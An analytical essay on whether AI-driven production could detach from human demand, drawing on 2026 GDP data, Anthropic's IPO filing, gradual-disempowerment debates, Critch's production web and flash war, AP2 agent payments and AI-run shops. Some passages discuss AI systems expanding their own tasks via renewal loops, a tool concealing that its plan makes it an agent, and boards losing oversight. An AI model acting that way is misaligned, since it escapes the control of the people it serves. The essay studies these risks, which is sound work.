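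Investment affects GDP growth far more than it affects the level of GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that the U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Investment contributed 3.74 percentage points and consumption 2.78, while net exports subtracted 3.21, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026). The bureau had first estimated growth of 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

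Estimates of AI's own contribution vary widely:

| Period | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 points of 2.5 percent average growth | Pantheon Macroeconomics |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 0.73 points of 2.1 percent growth | Federal Reserve Board economists |
| "Recent" growth, as of November 2026 | about 1.3 points | Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok |

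Fortune (2026) reported the first of these, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) the second, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) the third. The periods differ, and the definitions probably do too. The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists must infer its contribution from categories such as software and computing equipment. Much of the equipment is also imported, and imports do not add to US GDP.

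Furman used the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model to estimate how large the economy would have been without the boom. Data-centre spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 point of that went on imported equipment, so the buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. That figure is suitable for judging the boom's effect on American production but not for judging decoupling, because a server made in Taiwan and installed in Texas uses labour, materials and electricity whichever country's GDP includes them. The 2.5 percent that buyers spend is more informative for tracing output back to requests.

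Some common measures of economic health would not show decoupling. One is underlying private demand, which rose at a rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis defines it as consumer spending plus private fixed investment, so it could grow quickly in an economy where machines built more machines while household spending stood still.

### Why the investment still depends on people

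Economists on the Federal Reserve's staff attribute the boom in data-centre construction to "current and expected future demand for AI services". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that consumers and firms are adopting AI quickly, though most firms still use it lightly or not at all. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of people in the United States and 37 percent of workers had used generative AI tools by August 2025. The firms that buy AI mostly sell to households or governments, either directly or through other firms.

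The way companies pay for the buildout strengthens the link. The buildout could require 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, with debt supplying a growing share, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026). Lenders expect to be repaid from revenue, so if customers do not come, lending should stop, and construction with it. Investors may have badly overestimated demand, but building a data centre that finds no customers is an ordinary mistake. Decoupling would require construction to continue after customers had failed to appear.

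Consumer spending is only partly independent evidence, though. Rising share prices make households feel richer and spend more, and AI companies account for much of the rise. In Furman's simulation, the stock market boom and the buildout together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, twice the effect of the buildout alone. Some current consumption therefore depends on expectations of future AI revenue, which depend on expectations of future consumption. A fall in share prices would weaken both current consumption and expectations of AI revenue.

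The buildout can also hurt consumers without decoupling from them. Carollo and colleagues find that it has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. Furman notes that the extra demand raises interest rates, which holds back housing. People who never use AI therefore pay part of the cost of building it, usually because other people hope the services will be worth it.

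A break would show up in the share of AI computing that traces, through every chain of sales, to consumption by households and governments. In the two-service illustration, that share falls from 100 percent before the investment orders to 50 percent after them, because 50 of the 100 units of compute then trace to investment. A fall like that is normal in a construction boom, so economists would have to follow each year's new capacity through its working life to tell a boom from decoupling. Computing installed in 2026 may spend its first years training models and designing chips. Expected human spending would no longer explain the orders if most of that computing was still doing such work when it wore out, if the same was true of the capacity that replaced it, and if investment kept rising anyway.

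Nobody publishes a figure for how much machine output traces back to human requests, and existing accounts would allow only a rough estimate. Input-output tables use industry averages, so a hospital and an advertising company that spend the same amount on data services appear to buy the same thing. Tracing imported equipment would require tables covering many countries. Data-centre operators would also have to report how much computing goes to paying customers and how much to research and training. Among paying customers, they would have to separate those outside the AI industry from AI companies buying from each other. Sales between AI companies may well eventually serve a consumer, but their volume alone is not evidence that they do.

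## When firms and institutions make the requests

Many request chains lead back to an organisation. When a bank pays for an AI service, the request usually comes from a manager spending the bank's money, but sometimes it comes only from a program with permission to spend that money. The manager asks for whatever the bank rewards, which may be something that nobody at the bank and none of its customers wants for its own sake.

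### How much AI work organisations order

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion.

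Most of this money comes from businesses. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that enterprise customers supply 80 percent of revenue and that more than 1,000 have contracts worth over $1 million a year. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that the company's filing counts 11,900 customers above $100,000. The research firm Sacra notes that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10 percent.

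Anthropic sells more to businesses than some of its rivals, so the 80 percent figure can't be generalized to the whole industry. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4 percent of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Gemini. But more than 60 percent of American AI users say they use AI for work, which means many requests typed into consumer products also serve an employer.

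Households look more important when AI use is measured in conversations instead of dollars. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies about 35 percent of conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. These figures cover chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. Personal use is less common in Claude Code, its coding agent. Requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. Such requests plainly come from people who want the answer, but they bring in far less money than corporate contracts.

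### How far business use is automated

Companies can connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface, and the software can then send requests without anyone typing them. Anthropic (2026) describes this traffic as mostly business use. Describing data from February 2026, the marketing news site PPC Land gives automated trading as an example of work where people are largely absent from individual interactions. The AI monitors market positions, proposes investments and informs traders.

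The available figures don't show a steady rise in automation. PPC Land reports that automation's share of API traffic fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, but attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found a slight increase in collaborative use, in which AI complements the user's work. If a change of classification can move the figure that much, the trend is weak evidence of how many decisions companies have handed over.

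Comparing products is more informative. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Across all kinds of output, the company rates Claude Code sessions 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of AI autonomy, and about two thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more of the same task. A single prompt is still a human request, but the person who writes it leaves the system to make most of the choices they could have corrected over 13 rounds.

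### An order on its way down a company

Suppose that a pension fund owns most of a supermarket chain, and that a retired teacher is one of the fund's members. The teacher wants a secure old age. By the time an AI service receives an order, the request has changed several times:

| Who passes on the order | What the next link must deliver | What the order leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher, to the pension fund | A secure income | The wish for a decent grocer nearby |
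| Pension fund, to the board | A higher return | How members want the money made |
| Board, to the chief executive | Higher earnings this year | Effects that show up later |
| Chief executive, to the marketing department | Two more points of market share | Whether the extra sales are profitable |
| Marketing department, to procurement software | 10,000 new shoppers at under $20 each | Whether those shoppers gain by switching |
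| Procurement software, to the AI service | The cheapest adverts that get enough clicks | Whether people who click buy anything |

When the fund instructs the board, it replaces human wants with a measure, financial return. The fund's members want different things from life, and a higher return is the one request they can easily make together. This is very useful because it lets thousands of strangers own a business without agreeing about anything else. It also usually works tolerably well, since the chain earns money only if shoppers choose to pay for its food.

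Market share is a worse guide than profit. The chain can gain share by selling below cost, which may please shoppers for a while but leaves the teacher's pension worse off. If the fund also owns a rival chain, it may be paying one company to take customers from the other. Clicks are an even worse guide, because an advert can attract them without selling any food.

Every AI service in this chain could be fully bounded. The advertising service delivers its adverts within budget and stops, and its task requires no information about the teacher. Drexler's engineering example begins with a conversation to find out what the client wants, but here the client is procurement software, which can only repeat its specification.

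Sometimes an organisation places an order that nobody in it wants. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The story is secondhand, but it illustrates that tracing a request to a person doesn't establish that the person wanted the result. Someone presumably gave the software permission to spend, but they did not want half a billion dollars' worth of AI. Franzen reports that Anthropic's filing also warns that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it.

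A company can write an aim other than profit into its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Executives are therefore told to pursue more than profit, but they still face commercial pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

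### When the chief executive has nothing to add

The AI researcher Richard Ngo critiques Drexler's model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepts for the sake of argument that the first superintelligent system might consist of services, but argues that companies would still want to remove people from the process for efficiency. Suppose one service gives a chief executive strategic advice that the executive cannot improve, and another carries it out better than any human manager could. Ngo concludes that the company then has no reason to keep the chief executive. The services would merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and the company might well give it a goal like "maximise shareholder value".

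That goal is as open-ended as the one in Drexler's example of a money-making system. Ngo reports that Drexler, the main advocate of the services model, agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. However, Drexler expects senior people to keep making strategic decisions.

Ngo's argument covers choosing a strategy and carrying it out, but leaves out that a chief executive also helps decide what the company is for and answers to the board for the result. Better advice about winning market share does not settle whether the company should pursue it. A family that wants to keep its factory open in its home town would still have to tell the system so, and might want a human manager who understands why.

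But many boards have already reduced this part of the job to a number. If a board judges its chief executive only by the share price, it has little reason to keep a person in the post once an AI system raises the price more reliably. Measures therefore replace human wants before AI systems replace human executives, and the first change makes the second easier. A board could avoid Ngo's outcome by ordering one bounded project at a time, but then the directors would have to think of the projects and decide when to stop.

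### Why institutions have mostly served people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest why organisations that run on such measures have still served people fairly well. In their example, farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas cooperate to supply a cup of coffee, mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay because the customer also does useful work. Companies need people as workers and buyers, so they have to offer something people want in both roles.

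People sometimes use this dependence deliberately, by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues think its unintended effects matter more. Employers have to keep workers alive, trained and willing to turn up, whether or not the owners care about them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these effects are easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without them.

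AI first weakens firms' and institutions' dependence on workers. A socially harmful industry that struggles to recruit could use competent AI instead. Bounded services would do the work just as autonomous agents would, unless their developers made them refuse. Drexler finds it reassuring that these services have no will of their own, but employees have sometimes stopped an organisation because they had a will of their own and were reluctant to do what it asked.

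Several incentives favour replacing human workers with AI. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, while using AI carries few equivalent costs. Copying software also costs less than training a person, who needs years to acquire expertise. And if companies and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the human skills it requires before AI can do it, which makes automation more attractive.

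Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers no longer find it worthwhile to maintain the infrastructure people rely on. In such an economy, food might become expensive even while entertainment was almost free.

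Companies' dependence on customers is harder to remove than their dependence on workers. A supermarket without employees still needs someone to buy the food. For companies to stop needing human customers, purchasing power would have to move away from people altogether, not just stop coming from wages. The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that this would not happen.

### Human owners would still have the money

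*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but asks why AI systems would end up with the money. If machines earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI advisers invest it for them. Competition does not obviously require AI systems to own anything, since a person can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

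Even if AI systems earned wages, copying could keep them low. New copies would compete for the same work until each earned just enough to rent the computing it runs on. That would create a large demand for chips but leave the systems with nothing to spend on wants of their own. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and give the revenue to people.

The reply strongly counters the claim that automation alone moves purchasing power from people to machines. It also shifts the argument to owners' rights, which are more complicated than they seem when companies keep their profits or own each other.

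#### Profits that companies keep

Suppose an AI company earns $100 and spends all of it on computing. If the investment is sound, the owners are $100 richer on paper. One of them can sell shares to buy groceries, but that cash comes from the buyer's savings, and the company's $100 has still been spent on computing. Owners as a group can consume the profit only if companies eventually pay it out through dividends or share buybacks. If companies never do, the result is von Neumann's economy without consumers.

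Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will pay no dividends, has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Paying no dividends is normal for a young company, and Nolan notes that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, so it has little to distribute. But its ordinary shareholders could not force a payout, because a single share that the co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the trust picks most of the directors. People still decide whether to pay out profit, though most of those with a claim on it have no part in the decision.

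Ownership therefore protects human demand only if some human owners are able and willing to make a company stop reinvesting. A tax on profits can reach money that a company does not pay out as dividends, but only if the law counts that money as profit. One commenter on the reply points out that machines could blur the lines between consumption, trade and investment to avoid tax, much as companies can. For example, if a company may deduct the whole cost of a new data centre at once, it can reinvest all its earnings and report no taxable profit.

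#### Companies that own companies

Ownership by other companies doesn't by itself keep income from people. Suppose two firms each earn $100 from customers, each owns 60 percent of the other, and people own the remaining 40 percent of each. If the firms pay out everything they receive, money passes back and forth between them in shrinking amounts until people have received the full $200.

The result changes if each firm pays out only half of what it receives. Each firm's total payout, d, includes half of the dividends that come from the other:

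d = ½(100 + 0.6d)

Each firm then pays out about $71, of which people get 40 percent, or about $57 from the two firms together. Without the cross-ownership, the same policy of paying out half would have given them $100. They get less because each company the money passes through can keep some of it.

Cross-ownership also affects control. If the firms could vote their 60 percent stakes, each management could keep the other in office against the wishes of every human shareholder. Delaware law blocks this because a company cannot vote shares in its own majority owner, but a larger group of firms with small stakes in each other may escape the rule. Anthropic's business partners hold shares that normally carry no vote, which limits their control, but they can still have great influence as suppliers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, the company owes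 at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models.

#### People who own nothing

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to earn significant income from it. The reply treats the resulting extreme concentration of economic power among human beings as a serious but different danger. It would not be decoupling, just as the automated economy that builds yachts for a few thousand owners is not. Drexler's work offers little guidance on this danger; a summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists the future of economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored.

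One commenter observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic's planned share sale would let them invest in that company, but only if they have savings. The commenter also pointed out that losing savings is more dangerous in an economy without wages. A worker who loses them can keep working, while someone who lives entirely on investments may starve.

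The reply proposes that governments tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People who own nothing would become owners and would no longer need yearly government payments. This is the most promising remedy in the exchange. Kulveit objected that both taxation and property rights depend on the state, so the remedy makes people rely on it more. The reply's author answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but today's states also depend on people who work and pay taxes.

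### A ring of firms with no customer at the end

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes the production web, a scenario in which automated firms trade at machine speed. Companies adopt "management assistant" software that replaces managers and sometimes chief executives, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start trading with each other and with robot factories until they are collectively self-sufficient. People enjoy cheap goods for years, but even the firms' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

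Critch, an AI researcher, tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being left behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the group arrives no matter who is in front. Similarly, pressure to produce could drive the production web no matter which company or machine takes each step, so making one firm's AI safer would not be enough to stop it.

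A smaller version shows the difficulty for bounded services. A mining firm sells metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a builder, which builds new mines for the mining firm. Each firm delivers only what its customer ordered, and every service inside it stops when the job is finished. No household buys anything, so the orders trace back in a circle from firm to firm. But as in von Neumann's economy, the decision to expand has to come from outside the services, perhaps from a company policy that nobody has cancelled.

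The alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged Critch on this point, asking why an AI that really works for a firm's shareholders would aim to maximise production. He argued that it could automate completely, trade as fast as its rivals and hand over the proceeds, while telling the board where events were heading. Critch replied that the boards would already have told their automated chief executives to check in less often, because meetings slow a company down and rivals had dropped them. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but they would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano considers a system that keeps its directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want to be a standard case of misaligned AI, so on his view Critch's story assumes the failure it is supposed to explain.

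They also disagreed about how much it costs to serve people. A firm that reinvests everything grows faster than one that pays its owners, so it might eventually take over. Christiano thought that this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose that the average owner saves 99 percent of income and a more generous spender saves 95 percent. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the spender keeps this fraction of the original share of the world's wealth:

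G^(s/S − 1)

G is how many times larger the average owner's wealth has become, s is the spender's saving rate and S is the average rate. After 10,000-fold growth, the spender keeps about 69 percent of the original share. (Christiano's rough estimate was half.) Someone who saves only 50 percent ends up with about 1 percent of the original share, but is still about 100 times richer than at the start. This kind of competition can therefore produce relative disempowerment long before it makes any owner poor.

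Critch replied that owners who want to keep their influence will often find it easiest to invest in the firms that pursue only growth, or to copy them. In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out.

Christiano seems to be right about money. Paying owners 5 percent of a vast income is a small handicap, and a firm can do it without slowing any decision. But asking owners what they want takes human time, and that delay matters more as machines get faster. Critch's story is more plausible as an account of owners who keep receiving dividends but stop following what their firms do than of firms that leave their owners with nothing.

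### Governments need no customers

Unlike a supermarket, which has to persuade people to buy its food, an army can order a thousand drones without selling anything. National accounts treat the army's purchase as final demand, so it passes the test of tracing output back to a final buyer. Passing that test doesn't show that the purchase serves the public, which taxpayers and voters can judge only indirectly.

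Suppose two countries each order 10 percent more weapons than the other ordered last time. Their orders nearly double in seven rounds. A minister signs each order for an understandable reason, but neither population is necessarily safer at the end. AI could make the rounds much shorter by designing and building the weapons faster. The ring of firms needed a policy of expansion to keep going, and here each country expands because it fears the other.

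Critch also describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to watch each other's arsenals. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, people make the final decision, but they have instructions to retaliate and the malfunctioning system misinforms them, with the same result. Both systems carried out their governments' requests for protection. The danger came from the policy of answering threats with threats, which neither government could change alone.

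A participant in the discussion with Christiano was more hopeful about governments. A few powerful states already regulate companies and have avoided nuclear war, so leaders with truthful AI advisers would have the means and the motive to stop a production web before it killed them. Because these states are few, they could reach a bargain more easily. This argument depends on the advisers giving accurate warnings and the leaders listening to them.

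States are limited by their dependence on citizens rather than customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments need taxes, officials and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that raised its money from AI companies and policed its streets with machines could become similarly independent of its citizens, even if every machine were a bounded service that only followed orders.

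*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that political leaders would lose power in this way. Ordinary citizens might, but leaders could ask their AI systems for honest advice and change course. Kulveit answered that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. For example, the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say over what happens to it. Another commenter replied that British kings lost their powers through open conflict rather than quiet drift, since Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament and James II was overthrown.

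That history is poor evidence for a gradual loss of control, but it does show why it mattered that rulers needed people. Parliament could resist the king because it could raise its own money and soldiers. A household that lives on a share of AI taxes can still vote, but it has no wage taxes it could refuse to pay, and a government with automated forces would not need anyone from that household to serve.

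## How standing instructions turn services into agents

The ring of firms and the two rearming countries keep going because of a policy that nobody has cancelled. Such a policy is a standing instruction, which generates new tasks until someone cancels it. A bounded service stops when it finishes its task, but a standing instruction can start it again the next morning. With enough restarts, services that all stop on time can together behave like an autonomous agent.

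### A job that ends

A job is bounded if it has a task, a cap on resources, a deadline and a stopping test. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a program to restock the coffee shelf. The program may spend up to $100, has until six o'clock, and should stop once the shelf holds 30 bags. Normally the stopping test ends the job, but if a faulty sensor never registers the thirtieth bag, the program stops when it runs out of money or time.

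Without the stopping test, the program would probably spend the whole $100 every time, because more coffee would always count as a better result. Without the cap and the deadline, the faulty sensor could keep it buying coffee indefinitely. Minsky's chess player, which turns all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, has a task but no stopping test, cap or deadline.

### The renewal loop

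The shopkeeper soon gets tired of placing the same order and adds three pieces of software. A scheduler starts the program at seven every morning, a memory keeps notes from one day to the next, and an automatic renewal provides another $100 and a new deadline. Each day's job still ends by six o'clock, but the process as a whole repeats indefinitely.

What this process can do depends largely on its memory. With no memory, the program restocks the same shelf every day. If it records sales, it can order more coffee before a holiday, which is still the job the shopkeeper asked for. If it may also write down its own task for the next day, its work can expand beyond that job. On Monday it notes that tea would sell well, and on Tuesday it looks for a supplier. By the end of the month it is renting a storeroom and advertising to nearby offices, although the shopkeeper only told it to keep the shop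 profitable. The program has become an autonomous agent, since it pursues an open-ended goal and chooses its next tasks without a new human request.

An auditor who examined any single day would find a task, a cap, a deadline and a program that stopped on time. Drexler argues that a bounded task gives a system no reason to acquire resources, and this is true of one day's restocking. But renewing the job creates a process that will still be running next year, and that process has reasons to acquire resources such as a storeroom, even if no single day's job does.

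### A fixed cap and a growing one

The shopkeeper could limit spending in two ways that look the same on the first day. The program may spend $100 a day, or it may spend 10 percent of the shop's balance, which starts at $1,000. Suppose that the balance grows by 1 percent a day after all costs. The second cap on day t is then

cap = 0.10 × $1,000 × 1.01ᵗ

and it doubles about every 70 days. Over a year the balance multiplies about 38 times, and the cap grows with it:

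| | $100 a day | 10 percent of the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap at the start | $100 | $100 |
| Daily cap after 90 days | $100 | $245 |
| Daily cap after one year | $100 | about $3,780 |
| Most the program may spend in the first year | $36,500 | about $368,000 |

No real shop grows by 1 percent a day for long, but slower growth has the same effect over more years. Under the percentage cap, the program's budget grows as the program succeeds, without anyone having to decide to increase it, as they would under the fixed cap.

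Percentage caps are popular for good reason, since a busier shop needs more stock and a failing one should buy less. If the balance shrank by 1 percent a day, a percentage cap that started at $100 a day would fall to about $2.55 by the end of the year, whereas a fixed cap would let the program keep spending $100 a day until the money ran out. But a percentage cap also rises with the balance, so it sets no fixed limit on spending when the shop does well.

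The shopkeeper can also stop the growth by withdrawing each day's gain, which is $10 at the start, and living on it. The balance then stays at $1,000 and the cap at $100. The withdrawals give the owner an income and keep the program's budget from growing, whereas a company that reinvests everything pays its owner nothing and lets the budget grow.

### The plan maker and the plan executor

Long-term aims can also arise when people connect two services that each work for a short time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, asked Rohin Shah why nobody would connect a few AI services in a straightforward way and end up with a general agent. Shah answered that all the parts would be optimising over short periods, and asked where the long-term optimisation was supposed to come from. In the same exchange, Shah gave the example of a planner that thinks for an hour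 and an executor that carries out the next step.

Dai answered that it would come from the plan, and Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals then move "one level up", from the service to the plan that the service writes.

Shah still thought the pair was safer than a single trained agent, and not only because people can read the plan. Nobody has trained the pair as a whole to pursue one goal, so its goal depends on what people ask the planner for. They can change the request later, and they can compare each plan with a model of what humans would approve. Shah hoped these checks would be easy enough to become normal practice.

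Dai pictured a user who wants quick results and retrains the planner to write for machines, so that no person could follow the plan. Dai argued that if the pair is safe only because its makers designed the planner to accept correction, then that design matters much more than the planner being a service. Shah agreed that this was an important disagreement and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to settle it.

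Dai seems to be right that bounded parts don't guarantee a bounded whole. But a planner and an executor that run once still finish, since even a plan for curing cancer has a last step. The pair becomes open-ended when the executor reports its results to the planner and the planner writes a new plan without being asked. This is the same loop as the shopkeeper's, with the plan serving as memory. It also weakens Shah's best point, because people can redirect the planner only if they return to it, and a standing instruction means they never have to.

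### When the best plan is to keep the planner running

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that an AI tool might itself recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. Suppose the tool has to find the best realistic plan for reaching some goal with the resources its owner controls. The tool is one of those resources and may be more capable than any of the others. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to have the tool pursue the goal as an agent.

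The plan need not make this explicit. It might copy the tool's software into another system, or have the owner consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong adds that a tool with the wrong preferences might conceal this part of the plan, but the argument doesn't depend on deception. If the shopkeeper asks for the cheapest way to keep the shelves full for a year, a hired manager might cost $50,000 and a continuously running program a few thousand, so the advice to leave the program running could be sound.

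One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would disobey if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that an order to stop the current algorithm does not require the tool to limit its later effects. A tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. The commenter answered that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn itself into an agent with a lasting goal of making paperclips, because such an agent would never stop.

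Both have a point. An agent that never stops is a poor way to carry out an order that includes stopping, so Armstrong's argument matters most for goals that have no end. But a job can leave commitments that outlast it. A program told to find a storeroom by Friday may finish on time by signing a three-year lease, and someone then has to earn the money for the rent. A good stopping test would therefore cover contracts, staff and scheduled programs as well as the program that did the job.

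Armstrong's argument is a thought experiment that assumes a tool counts itself among the available resources. Armstrong admitted it was still unclear how far such a toy example applied to real systems. Other commenters described a more ordinary route. One called the step from answering questions to acting as an agent a natural progression in automation, and pointed to "daemons", background programs that people trust to run without supervision. Another asked how to keep people from adding a little more independence each time it seemed like a good idea.

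Short-sighted services give people a reason to add longer-term planning. In one commenter's example, a machine told to solve a problem as cheaply as possible sells one of its own modules online because the current problem doesn't require it. The next day, its owner has a problem that requires the missing module. After a mistake like this, the owner will want a system that remembers past jobs and prepares for future ones.

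Drexler expects people to supply the open-ended goals themselves, and he writes of the "possibility (or likelihood)" that they will build the money-maximizers he warns about. He does not propose a limit on standing instructions, though money-making systems would be an obvious place for one.

### Permission to pay while the user is away

Companies have begun to sell the parts of the renewal loop as products. Ledge.ai's *AIに事業運営を丸ごと任せる Andon Labs、AIエージェント基盤「Pion」を研究プレビュー公開* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced always-on agents at its 2026 developer conference. The outlet also reports that Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, has released an early version of Pion, a platform for handing a whole business to AI.

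A program that works while its user is away also needs a way to pay. In September 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such payments. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. According to AP2's roadmap, the first version covered purchases made with the user present. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a later version that also covers purchases made while the user is away.

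Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The purchase then takes five steps:

1. The shopping agent writes the conditions into an "open mandate", a digital record that reveals any tampering.
2. The user reads the conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The user leaves, and the agent watches for a suitable offer.
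4. When it finds one, the agent signs a "closed mandate" for that particular purchase.
5. The merchant and the payment provider use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

A merchant who is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm. These precautions are strict because AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or message gives the model new instructions. The limits are meant to restrict the damage a model can do even when it is under an attacker's influence.

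The shoe purchase is a bounded job, with a task, a price limit and a natural end. AP2 also lets an agent use the same payment mandate repeatedly, either on demand or at set intervals from daily to annual. Limits on the number of payments and on total spending are optional. An expiry time is optional too, though the specification recommends one as short as the task permits, and one sample mandate expires after an hour. The rules therefore appear to allow a mandate for up to $100 every day with no maximum count, total budget or expiry date. Such a mandate would work like the shopkeeper's fixed cap and last until someone cancelled it.

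AP2's published spending limits are all fixed amounts. A limit of 10 percent of a balance would need a new type of condition, which the standard allows developers to define. A business could also get a growing budget from software that holds its account and issues new mandates as the balance rises. The specification does not cover an agent passing its mandate to another agent, although this would often be useful to an orchestrator.

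These checks establish whether a purchase matches what the user signed, but not whether the user still wants it. The longer a mandate lasts, the weaker the signature becomes as evidence of what the user wants now. AP2 deals with this mainly by recommending that shopping agents limit how long mandates last, notify users and let them manage active mandates.

### Shops that AI models run

Several companies have given AI models the kind of instruction that turns a loop into an agent. In June 2025 Anthropic reported on a trial in which its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions: the model was to generate profits by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They included a resource limit but no deadline and no profit level at which to stop. The shop lost money, partly because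 employees talked the model into selling metal cubes at a loss.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company switched to newer models and gave the shopkeeper customer records, better stock records and a way to set reminders for itself, which amounted to a memory and a simple scheduler. The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Procedures also helped, such as making the model research prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

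People still did much of the work. They delivered goods, filled shelves and kept the models out of bad deals, including a contract to lock in the price of onions, which would have broken a 1958 US law. Anthropic also withheld access to payments so that the shopkeeper had to check with a person before buying anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can pursue profit for months, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human help.

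Andon Labs, which had helped run the office shop, later opened a store in San Francisco. The AI manager, Luna, had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In the company's businesses, a lead agent assigns buying, customer messages and logistics to other agents, and human staff do the physical tasks, according to Fortune (2026).

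*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote a policy on lateness, forgot it, and needed a reminder before it dealt with an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), which also reports that AI agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts. This is a practical weakness of today's loops, since a standing instruction is of little use if the system keeps waiting to be told what to do next.

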